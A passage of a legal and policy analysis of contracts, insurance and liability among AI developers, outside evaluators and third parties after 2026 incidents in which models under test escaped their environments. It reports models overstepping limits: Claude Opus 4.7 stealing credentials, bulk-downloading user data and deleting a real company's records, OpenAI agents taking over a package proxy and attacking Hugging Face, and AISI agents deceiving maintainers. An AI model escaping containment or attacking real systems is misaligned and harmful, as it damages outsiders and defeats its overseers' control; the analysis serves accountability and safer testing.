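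Irregular believed its environments were offline, so in January it could have signed a warranty saying so in good faith. Its customers could then have brought a claim afterwards, but they would have had no warning. A promise to test the connection before every run and send the customer the result would have been more useful, because a missing result would also have been a sign of trouble. Anthropic's August practices already require the test, but they don't require the result to be sent to the customer.

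An evaluator can promise specific precautions, such as installing security updates within a set time and testing the sandbox by attacking it before use, but it cannot honestly promise that the sandbox software has no unknown flaws.

Warranties can also let customers rely on an evaluator's temporary safeguards. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new containment process. With a warranty, a customer would not have to rely on that report, and Irregular would have to give notice before reconnecting any of the models.

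The developer should also give warranties, for example that its prompt matches the agreed setup. Both sides could sign a one-page description of each exercise that states the network access. This would be a simple version of the process Irregular has promised and would make a later "misunderstanding" much easier to resolve.

An audit right lets the customer check whether the other side is keeping its promises. *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* (Lee and Ramsden, 2026) advises customers to ask AI vendors how they limit network access during evaluations as well as in their products. Asking would probably not have revealed Irregular's mistake, because Irregular did not know about it, but a connection test run under an audit right would have. Anthropic's consultant terms include no right to inspect the consultant's systems.

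An evaluator can fairly object to inspections by customers, since one customer's inspector might see another's unreleased model or test results. An independent auditor could instead inspect the shared environment once and report to every customer, which would also cost less than separate audits. Each customer could still do the connection test from inside its own runs without seeing anyone else's.

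### Indemnities and liability caps

Anthropic's consultant terms require the consultant to indemnify Anthropic, which means covering its losses from the consultant's negligence or breach of contract, among other things. Anthropic makes no similar promise to the consultant.

A one-way indemnity would fit the summer's incidents badly. Irregular left the connection open, but Anthropic wrote the prompt, switched off the filters and trained the model. It would make more sense for each party to cover losses arising from the controls it was responsible for. The contract would also have to specify who pays first while the parties argue, because an affected company needs immediate help with its systems. Kohel notes that standard indemnities often cover infringement claims but rarely cover losses from a model that exceeds its intended scope. He wants contracts to specify who pays for an outsider's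 repairs, forensic investigation and notification costs. Such a clause only allocates the loss between the contracting parties and does not determine what an outsider can claim.

A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Kohel says vendors routinely insist on a cap equal to 12 months' fees. National Law Review describes caps set at a multiple of the fees. Kohel suggests a failure of isolation might deserve a separate, higher cap or no cap.

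Suppose a model under test damages an outsider's systems, the developer pays $1.5 million to put things right, and the evaluator was entirely at fault. The evaluator would owe the developer these amounts:

| Cap in the contract | Evaluator paid $200,000 | Nonprofit that takes no fee |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for the work | $200,000 | $0 |
| Three times the fees | $600,000 | $0 |
| Separate cap of $1 million for isolation failures | $1 million | $1 million |
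| No cap | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

Anthropic's consultant terms use the cap in the top row. The cap makes no exception for the terms' broad indemnity, so read literally, the consultant would never owe more than the fee for the work. Both sides also give up claims for lost profits and indirect losses. A developer might therefore recover little beyond the fee if a faulty test forced it to delay a release. The same would probably be true if an invalid score led it to release a model with too few safeguards.

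A higher liability cap gives an evaluator more reason to take care, but only up to the amount it can pay. An evaluator with $1 million that accepts liability of up to $10 million can still pay at most $1 million unless it is insured for more.

### Insurance

An evaluator might need several insurance policies, and none clearly covers an attack by a model on a third party. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a company's cyber policy does not automatically cover its liability for an attack by its own AI agent. Errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services, generally requires a wrongful act by the company, such as failing to take reasonable precautions. General liability insurance might cover claims from third parties, but insurers have begun adding broad exclusions for AI.

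Insurance policies also often exclude deliberate acts. The law firm Stewarts argues that an agent's unauthorised attack should not count as the company's intentional wrongdoing. An insurer could still dispute this after a hacking test, because the evaluator told the model to attack a target, even though that target was not the victim.

Insurance written specifically for AI is scarce. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, puts the limit of Munich Re's policy on errors by AI models at $50 million. An evaluator needs to check whether such a policy also pays when its own staff misconfigure a firewall. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year and is considering one for agents. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks fall under policies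 that neither include nor exclude them. These policies may well pay, but perhaps only after a dispute.

The timing of a fault can also leave an evaluator without cover. Errors-and-omissions policies usually apply to claims made during the policy period, and some exclude conduct before a "retroactive date", according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). Suppose the evaluator in the example changed insurers on 1 June and its new policy excludes earlier conduct. If B makes a claim in August over the March mistake, neither policy covers it, because the old one has ended and the mistake predates the new one's retroactive date. B's contract should require a retroactive date before the evaluator's first test, and cover that continues for some years after the last one.

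Customers who share an evaluator may also have to share its insurance. The missing isolation at Irregular affected several developers and outside organisations, and an insurer might treat all the resulting claims as a single event. If the policy had a limit of $5 million per event, all the claimants would then share that amount. If the insurer counted separate events, more money might be available, but the evaluator would have to pay a deductible for each. Stewarts warns that this choice can make a policy either very valuable or worthless. A developer should therefore ask what the policy's limits are per event and per year, and how many other customers rely on it.

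Developers can also ask to become an "additional insured", which gives them rights under the evaluator's policy. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* advises companies to examine such provisions closely when a developer, an evaluator and a customer each control part of a system. Adding the developer puts another claimant under the same policy limit, so it does not help an outsider if that limit is too low.

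### Cloud and sandbox suppliers

An evaluator's ability to keep its promises depends on its subcontractors and suppliers. Anthropic's consultant terms take the usual approach, requiring the consultant to get written consent to use subcontractors and to remain responsible for their work. EPIC's *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026), an insurance broker's guide, recommends a clause on how a vendor's own suppliers use the customer's data. National Law Review recommends extending the vendor's indemnity to cover its subcontractors' acts.

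For testing work, the evaluator should also pass on to its suppliers the duties to keep records, report faults and preserve evidence. A company hired to build simulated networks could accept all of these. The deadlines for reporting faults need care because they add up. If a cloud company, a sandbox supplier and the evaluator each have 48 hours to warn the next company in the chain, the developer may not hear about a fault for six days. The contract could require the supplier to warn the evaluator and the evaluator's customers at the same time, at least about faults in the test environment's isolation.

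This will not work with every supplier. A large cloud company is unlikely to rewrite its standard terms for a business with 35 employees. Open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties, and AISI leaves the configuration of Inspect to its users. When a supplier refuses, the evaluator has to manage the risk itself by recording the exact version of each component, following the supplier's security notices and not relying on a single product for isolation. If the supplier later announces a flaw, the evaluator can use its run records to identify which customers' tests used the affected version.

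The developer should be wary of a contract that excuses the evaluator whenever a supplier is at fault, because the evaluator chose the supplier's component and decided what to rely on it for, as OpenAI did with its package proxy.

### What a small nonprofit can promise

An indemnity might ruin a donation-funded nonprofit such as METR even if Irregular, which raised $80 million from investors in 2025, could afford it. Negotiating the terms also takes resources. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on the agreements for its pilot risk assessments of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI (Neal & Leroy 2026).

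A nonprofit can afford to meet most of the contract terms that prevent harm. Software can write run records automatically, and those records make past runs cheap to check. Sending a notice costs almost nothing, and a connection test takes minutes. A small evaluator that cannot do these things probably should not run hacking tests in its own environment, however good its researchers are.

A small evaluator cannot afford an unlimited indemnity. The usual cap, which is based on fees, leaves the developer with no compensation if the evaluator is unpaid. With a separate cap of $1 million, a claim might force the evaluator to close, and the threat of one could make it reluctant to publish a critical report about the developer.

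The developer is usually better placed to carry the risk because it trained the model, asked for reduced safeguards and has far more money. It could cover the nonprofit's losses unless the nonprofit was grossly negligent or ignored an agreed precaution, and it could pay for insurance up to a stated limit. The contract should fix that support in advance and make it independent of the findings. Hurel and colleagues' list includes liability waivers for good-faith research, which would protect an evaluator from the developer's claims but would not compensate outsiders who were harmed.

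An evaluator with little to lose may be careless, but losing access to unreleased models would already be a severe penalty for METR, and the exception for ignored precautions would keep some financial pressure on it. For the most dangerous tests, the developer could also host the environment while the nonprofit designs the tasks and analyses the results. The nonprofit would then have to promise much less about containment, but it would need its own copy of the run records to show that the developer had not changed the test.

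## Who is legally responsible when a test does harm

A contract between a developer and an evaluator settles how they share a loss, but it cannot take away an outsider's rights. One such outsider is the company whose database Claude Opus 4.7 entered from one of Irregular's environments. The model took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company could consider suing Anthropic, Irregular or their suppliers. It could also report the break-in to the police, a data protection authority or, in the United States, a state attorney general.

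The company could not sue Claude. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that an AI agent is not a legal person, so liability has to fall on the people or organisations around it. Nobody has published the company's name or country, which would help determine which law applies. Most legal commentary on the incidents concerns American and English law, and no court in either country appears to have ruled on harm from an AI evaluation.

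The businesses the company wanted to sue would hold much of the evidence it needed. In US federal courts, a party that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, which ComplexDiscovery says may include agent and evaluation logs. The company's lawyers should ask for the transcripts and network logs at once, before the evaluator routinely deletes them.

### Negligence

Negligence is the company's most promising claim. The company would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

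English courts decide new questions of duty by comparing them with earlier cases. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped while their supervisors slept, and the offenders then damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. An evaluator that controls a hacking agent is in a similar position to the Home Office, and it has also told the agent to break into something. A defendant would reply that the yacht was moored close by, whereas an agent on the internet could harm almost anyone. That reply is stronger against a claim by the security company that happened to download Mythos 5's package than against a claim by a company whose name Irregular had used in the exercise.

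The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, said in a statement on AI and English private law this summer that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm (Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*). This would give Anthropic less protection than it seems to, because Anthropic commissioned the tests and chose the model's configuration. The panel also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human involvement (Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

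Under a well-known American test for the standard of care, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose each incident costs an outsider $100,000 and occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs, the upper end of Irregular's stated rate. A batch of 5,000 runs then carries an expected loss of $50,000, while testing the connection beforehand takes minutes.

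Irregular could answer that nobody knew the rate at the time and the field had no agreed rules. ComplexDiscovery agrees that AI evaluations have no settled legal standard of care. But courts can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible because their tugs lacked radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. Irregular also intended these tests to run offline, so the outsider would not need to prove that internet access is always unreasonable.

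Anthropic would say that it hired a specialist and reasonably believed the environment was sealed. The outsider would reply that Anthropic switched off its filters, set no scope in the prompt and never asked for proof of isolation. Anthropic's position is better than Irregular's, but its failure to ask for proof is hard to defend when isolation was the main safeguard left.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent in the Hugging Face incident if the flaw in its environment was not reasonably evident. That defence does not fit Irregular, because a simple test could have revealed its open connection. It is also weaker for OpenAI than the blog implies, because the company resumed testing three days after discovering that agents had taken over its package proxy.

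AISI would have to defend its decision to open its connection. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an English court may consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent a desirable activity, and testing dangerous models has public value. An outsider would point out that AISI could have tested the agents while monitoring them in real time.

Infrastructure providers are harder to hold liable. A cloud company that only rented out machines could say that its customer chose the network settings. JFrog would argue that OpenAI chose to rely on its package proxy as a security barrier.

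#### Causation

The usual test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Anthropic has said that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, which makes causation fairly easy to show against Irregular. Irregular could blame Claude's recklessness, but a harm can have several necessary causes, and two careless defendants can both be liable.

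The effect of Anthropic's prompt is less certain, since reminders of the scope often failed in its later experiments. The decision to run without filters is easier to connect to the harm, because Anthropic says the filters on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

In at least one case, models from more than one developer attacked the same domain, so its owner might not know whose model caused which damage. American law sometimes helps an owner in this position. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who could not prove whose pellet had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible. English law may allow a claim against a party whose breach made a "material contribution" to a single harm, and the UK panel sees no reason in principle to exclude AI cases (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026).

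A claim can succeed even if no one can explain why the model acted as it did. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that when an autonomous car runs a red light, a court could infer fault without examining the car's data. Similarly, if a model breaks into a system after its prompt said it was offline, a court could infer fault in how its environment was set up.

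#### Purely financial loss

The type of loss may be the company's biggest obstacle. Courts readily compensate personal injury and property damage but are reluctant to compensate financial loss that does not result from either. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on metal it could not melt while the power was off. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood, and California's highest court denied them compensation in negligence.

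The outsider would argue that deleting its records damaged its computer system, and that this damage led to the investigation and repair costs. The defendants would say that the hardware still works and that data is not physical property. On a sympathetic reading, repair costs seem recoverable, but lost sales would be difficult to recover. The owners of the 9,000 targets that Anthropic's research model scanned probably have no claim, unless the scan caused them some loss.

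Someone harmed by a test could also sue for trespass to goods, which protects property from interference. The UK Human Rights Blog cites *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2026), in which the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable for deliberately infecting a critic's phones with spyware, but reports no known ruling on an unintentional intrusion. In California, *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) also requires some harm to the computer or its operation, so a claim is stronger if the test deleted records than if it only copied them.

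AISI has the strongest case of any defendant here. It found no real-world harm, and a negligence claim requires damage. The maintainers its agent deceived lost time, but that would rarely be enough to support a claim. GitHub might have a contract claim if AISI was bound by the terms its agent accepted. When an agent violates a platform's terms, Lowenstein Sandler considers breach of those terms the most immediate basis for a legal claim.

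### When a client answers for its contractor

A client is usually not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, because the contractor runs its own business and decides how to do the work. The UK Supreme Court applied this rule in *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), holding that the bank was not vicariously liable for assaults by a self-employed doctor who examined its job applicants. Irregular has its own staff and several customers, so Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google would begin with this defence. AISI could not use it, because it ran its own test.

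The rule does not excuse a client's own carelessness, such as writing a poor prompt or choosing an incompetent contractor. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), the English Court of Appeal held a club liable for an injury after it hired an uninsured stunt team for a fireworks display without checking the team properly. Irregular was an established specialist, so the choice itself was probably reasonable.

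The exception for inherently dangerous work is more promising. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a client may be liable for a contractor's negligence if the work involves a special danger that the client should recognise. An outsider could argue that a hacking test without misuse filters is such work. Anthropic would reply that forgetting to close a connection was an ordinary slip, unrelated to the special danger. The outsider's argument is stronger, because the danger that isolation is supposed to prevent is a model reaching real systems.

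English law is less generous to the injured party. In *Honeywill & Stein v Larkin* (1934), a client was held liable after the photographer it had hired set fire to a cinema with a magnesium flash. But *Biffa Waste v Maschinenfabrik* (2008) limited this liability to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. Anthropic could argue that a properly sealed test is safe, and an English court would probably accept that.

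English law also recognises "non-delegable" duties, for which hiring a careful contractor is no defence. Mishcon de Reya gives the examples of an employer's duty to its workers and a hospital's duty to its patients. A developer has no comparable relationship with a stranger on the internet.

An outsider might instead argue that the developer is liable for the model's acts as an employer is for an employee's. In July, HSF Kramer called that question untested. The UK panel has since said that there can be no vicarious liability for an AI, because such liability arises only from the wrong of another legal person. The panel's statement does not bind the courts, though they are likely to consider it.

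### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it was careful. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine through shafts the reservoir's owner did not know about. *Cambridge Water* (1994) later narrowed the rule by requiring the type of damage to be foreseeable, and *Transco v Stockport* (2003) confined it to exceptionally dangerous uses of land that harm a neighbour's interest in land. A database does not fit this rule, and according to the UK Human Rights Blog, courts would probably not create a new one when negligence and trespass can deal with most incidents.

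American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced models belong in this category because no safeguard removes the risk entirely. He admits that the category has traditionally covered physical harm, not stolen data. Slabe (2026) reports in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the law professor Gabriel Weil makes a similar case, comparing frontier AI development to keeping wild animals.

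Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence is the better main basis for liability because it takes account of an activity's benefits to others.

The Irregular incidents are a poor test case for strict liability because an ordinary precaution, closing the connection, would have prevented them. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a US appeals court refused to impose strict liability for a chemical spill because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. The escape at OpenAI fits Porcaro's argument better because the agents exploited unknown flaws, although OpenAI had been warned that its barrier was weak. AISI's case adds little because its agents caused no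 known damage.

#### The EU's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the summer's incidents.

It would not clearly cover an unreleased model in a future test either. A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the EU market means supplying it there commercially for distribution or use, and giving a model to an evaluator before release probably doesn't count. Putting a product into service means its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before. A claimant could argue that a paid evaluation in Paris is commercial use. The developer would reply that a test comes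 before use of the product, which seems the more natural reading.

Even if that argument succeeded, a company could recover nothing for its database, because the directive lets only individuals claim and excludes data used for professional purposes, though one of the company's users might recover for deleted family photographs. The directive does not cover the purely financial cost of an investigation. Britain's older product liability law does not cover software, according to the UK Human Rights Blog.

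### Dividing the damages

If Irregular and Anthropic were both liable, the amount the outsider recovered could depend on whether they were liable jointly or only for their own shares. Suppose a court values the recoverable loss at $600,000 and attributes 60 per cent of the fault to the evaluator, 30 per cent to the developer and 10 per cent to the outsider, whose password was weak. Suppose the evaluator can pay only $100,000. The outsider bears $60,000 of the loss for its share of the fault.

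| Rule | Evaluator pays | Developer pays | Outsider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant is liable for the whole | $100,000 | $440,000 | $540,000 |
| Each defendant is liable for its own share | $100,000 | $180,000 | $280,000 |

English law generally follows the first rule and lets a defendant that pays more than its share claim a contribution from the other. California also follows the first rule for economic losses, but some American states use the second.

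In England and California, a weak password might reduce the damages but would not usually defeat the claim. Irregular's remark that the website it hit lacked common security practices could therefore matter in court.

### Hacking laws and unintended intrusions

Legislators wrote the main hacking laws for people who choose to break in. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the UK Computer Misuse Act both make mental state central:

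| Provision | What a prosecutor must show about the defendant's mind |
|---|---|
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation, which obtains information |
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation, which recklessly causes damage |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intent to gain access, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Knowledge that an act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about impairing a computer |

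Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) could plausibly rest on the word "recklessly", because a developer that disables a hacking model's safeguards and connects it to outside networks might be disregarding a known risk. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and did more damage than he intended. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a CFAA claim over a software update that unintentionally damaged cars.

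A difference in intent weakens both comparisons. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update, but Anthropic and Irregular wanted the model to attack only simulated machines. Recklessness under this part of the CFAA concerns the damage, so a prosecutor would still need to prove that the access was intentional. The best counterargument is that a company can act intentionally if it knows an intrusion is practically certain, but nobody has shown that either company knew this.

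Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real, but a model's written reasoning is not any employee's knowledge, and neither law expressly treats it as the company's knowledge. Lowenstein Sandler thinks the model's understanding may matter to foreseeability and supervision, but says it does not resolve any legal question of intent.

The CFAA also lets victims sue for damages, usually if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. Those losses include the cost of responding to an intrusion, so a CFAA claim would avoid much of the dispute over financial loss. But the victim must prove that the defendant violated the act with the required state of mind. The act also bars claims for negligent design of software, and a developer would rely on that bar if the case amounted to a complaint about how it built its model.

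In Britain, section 3 covers "causing an act to be done", which HSF Kramer says might include using an autonomous agent. Prosecutors would still have to find a person who knew the act was unauthorised. The firm doubts that the section's recklessness rule applies to someone who didn't know the agent would access an outsider's computer. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether Parliament should create an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do such harm.

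A prosecution over AISI's test would face the same problem. AISI's staff knew the agents were online but had not approved the attacks, and they stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. The case would be different if someone had watched an agent break into a real system and let it continue.

Calo doubts that a criminal case over the OpenAI incident would succeed, because a defendant would have to be at least reckless (UW Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026). But prosecutors have a reason to try. Cohen and colleagues note that a June 2026 executive order tells the US attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally.

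Slabe instead proposes a new offence, modelled on Britain's corporate offence of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that a company's AI system caused serious harm, and the company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. Mihailis Diamantis, another legal scholar, would treat an AI's conduct as that of the company that controls and benefits from it. Slabe's proposal suits testing better because it rewards companies for taking the precautions that were missing in the summer. But it would need to define the responsible company carefully, because Slabe's draft covers a defendant that both developed and deployed the system, which could leave out an evaluator such as Irregular.

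### Suing a government institute

AISI is part of a British government department, and the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government for wrongs committed by its staff largely as they would sue a private employer. An outsider who suffers a real loss could therefore bring a negligence claim in England.

An American outsider harmed by a test would have trouble suing AISI in US courts. US law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits, with an exception for certain wrongs committed in the United States. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. An appeals court dismissed the case because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. AISI could make the same argument about an agent running in Britain.

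If CAISI caused similar harm, the outsider would have to bring a claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which excludes claims over officials' policy choices. A deliberate decision to allow internet access might count as a policy choice, but breaking a mandatory safety rule would not. Clear internal rules would therefore also make it easier to hold the agency responsible.

### Claims and investigations so far

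None of the organisations that models entered during Irregular's tests appears to have sued or announced a settlement. Anthropic and Irregular did not answer when asked whether any of these organisations was considering legal action, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI and worked with it on repairs. Slabe points out that Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately. A smaller company that depends on the big developers has good commercial reasons to settle quietly. Such settlements may keep the courts from deciding who is legally responsible.

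The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September, in the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It seeks a court order stopping OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

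The suit, brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). LASST's claim to have suffered a loss has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's highest court let an organisation sue after it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. But private claimants cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so the suit could change OpenAI's practices without compensating a victim.

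California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. It alleges unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and a public nuisance, meaning harm to a considerable number of people. The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

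California seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay at most $200,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement separately. Court orders could matter much more than these penalties. The state wants orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up profits from unlawful practices.

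OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). That is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness, as *The T.J. Hooper* shows, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. The nuisance claim is easier to attack, because the state has to show a wider threat to the public and the known intrusions hit particular organisations.

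Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August after 15 states demanded records, according to Slabe. California's attorney general said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). In Congress, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed strange traffic from Irregular's environments before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic's first reply did not answer these questions. The answers would bear directly on negligence, because ignoring a warning is much worse than not noticing a fault.

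### Liability for a wrong result

Suppose an evaluator's faulty test understates a model's hacking ability. The developer releases the model with weak safeguards, a hospital buys it, and investors put money into the developer. The developer can sue the evaluator under their contract. The hospital and the investors have no contract with the evaluator and are in a similar position to people who rely on a company's audited accounts.

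In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants negligently certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was insolvent. A lender relied on the certificate and lost its money. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim, fearing liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". It allowed a claim for fraud, which can include certifying something without genuinely believing it.

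The House of Lords was similarly cautious in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in a company and then taken it over, relying on accounts that allegedly showed a profit when the company had made a loss. The court held that foreseeing that somebody might rely on the accounts was not enough to create a duty. The auditors owed none to Caparo as an investor, because the law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the company, not to guide decisions about buying shares.

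Under both cases, an evaluator that publishes a general report owes little to the readers who rely on it. This applies to AISI's published research and to Irregular's scores, which developers may quote to anyone. METR has an especially good defence for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, because it told readers not to treat that work as robust formal oversight.

An evaluator's legal risk grows when it knows who will use its result and for what. Under *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California lets people sue an auditor for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor intended to influence them in a particular transaction. If Irregular prepared a report knowing that a named hospital would use it to decide on a purchase, the hospital would have a reasonable case. New York also requires that the auditor did something linking itself to the person who relied on the report. An evaluator can reduce its risk by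 stating each report's purpose, intended readers and limits.

Government evaluators have further protection in the United States. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a family overpaid for a house after a negligent government appraisal, and the Supreme Court held that the government was immune from claims based on misrepresentation. A company that relied on a wrong score from CAISI would face the same obstacle.

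A court might be more willing to find that an evaluator owed a duty if someone was physically injured. In *The Nicholas H* (1995), a surveyor allowed a damaged ship to sail and it sank, but the House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed no duty to the cargo's owners. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as airworthy did owe a duty to an injured passenger. Someone hurt after an evaluator wrongly passed a dangerous model would rely on *Perrett*. The evaluator would answer that the developer decided to release the model and that a criminal misused it. An inspector who decides whether an aircraft may fly has far more control over the danger than METR has when a developer releases a model.

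The developer may be easier to sue than the evaluator, because it chooses which results to publish and what to say about them. California's case against OpenAI depends partly on statements about safety, and the state does not need to show that any evaluator owed the public a duty.

### Anthropic's "as if the responsibility were ours alone"

In July, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A claimant against Anthropic would certainly quote this statement, but it does not admit that Anthropic owed anyone a duty, broke it or must pay. The phrase describes how Anthropic plans its repairs, and the same sentence says that many factors contributed and refers to a "blameless postmortem", a review meant to find causes without assigning fault. The statement also does not release Irregular from liability, because Anthropic cannot waive a third party's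 claim.

Other parts of the post are more useful to a claimant. Anthropic wrote that several measures on its side and Irregular's could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. This is close to an admission that practical precautions were available, but a court would still have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have taken them before July.

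US federal courts generally do not let a claimant use later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not punished for making repairs. This rule should cover Anthropic's August practices but probably not Anthropic's description of what went wrong, because a claimant can usually use a company's own statements against it. In England, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, but a factual account can still be evidence.

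Anthropic offered the reassurance that its normal safeguards would have blocked Claude's behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. The statement may also be Anthropic's most awkward, because if it is true, the remaining question would be whether it was reasonable to switch the safeguards off without first confirming that the environment was sealed.

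## Access, payment and independence after the incidents, September to December 2026

An evaluator working inside Anthropic could check the logs behind a claim like the one Casar questioned. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. As a first step he promised embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work in the developer's offices and use its internal systems. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

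*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports that both companies had privately sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic softened its position during the talks. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

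### METR's team at Anthropic

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves the team with few people who can check its reasoning against the evidence.

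METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto those views and can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In June, by contrast, OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

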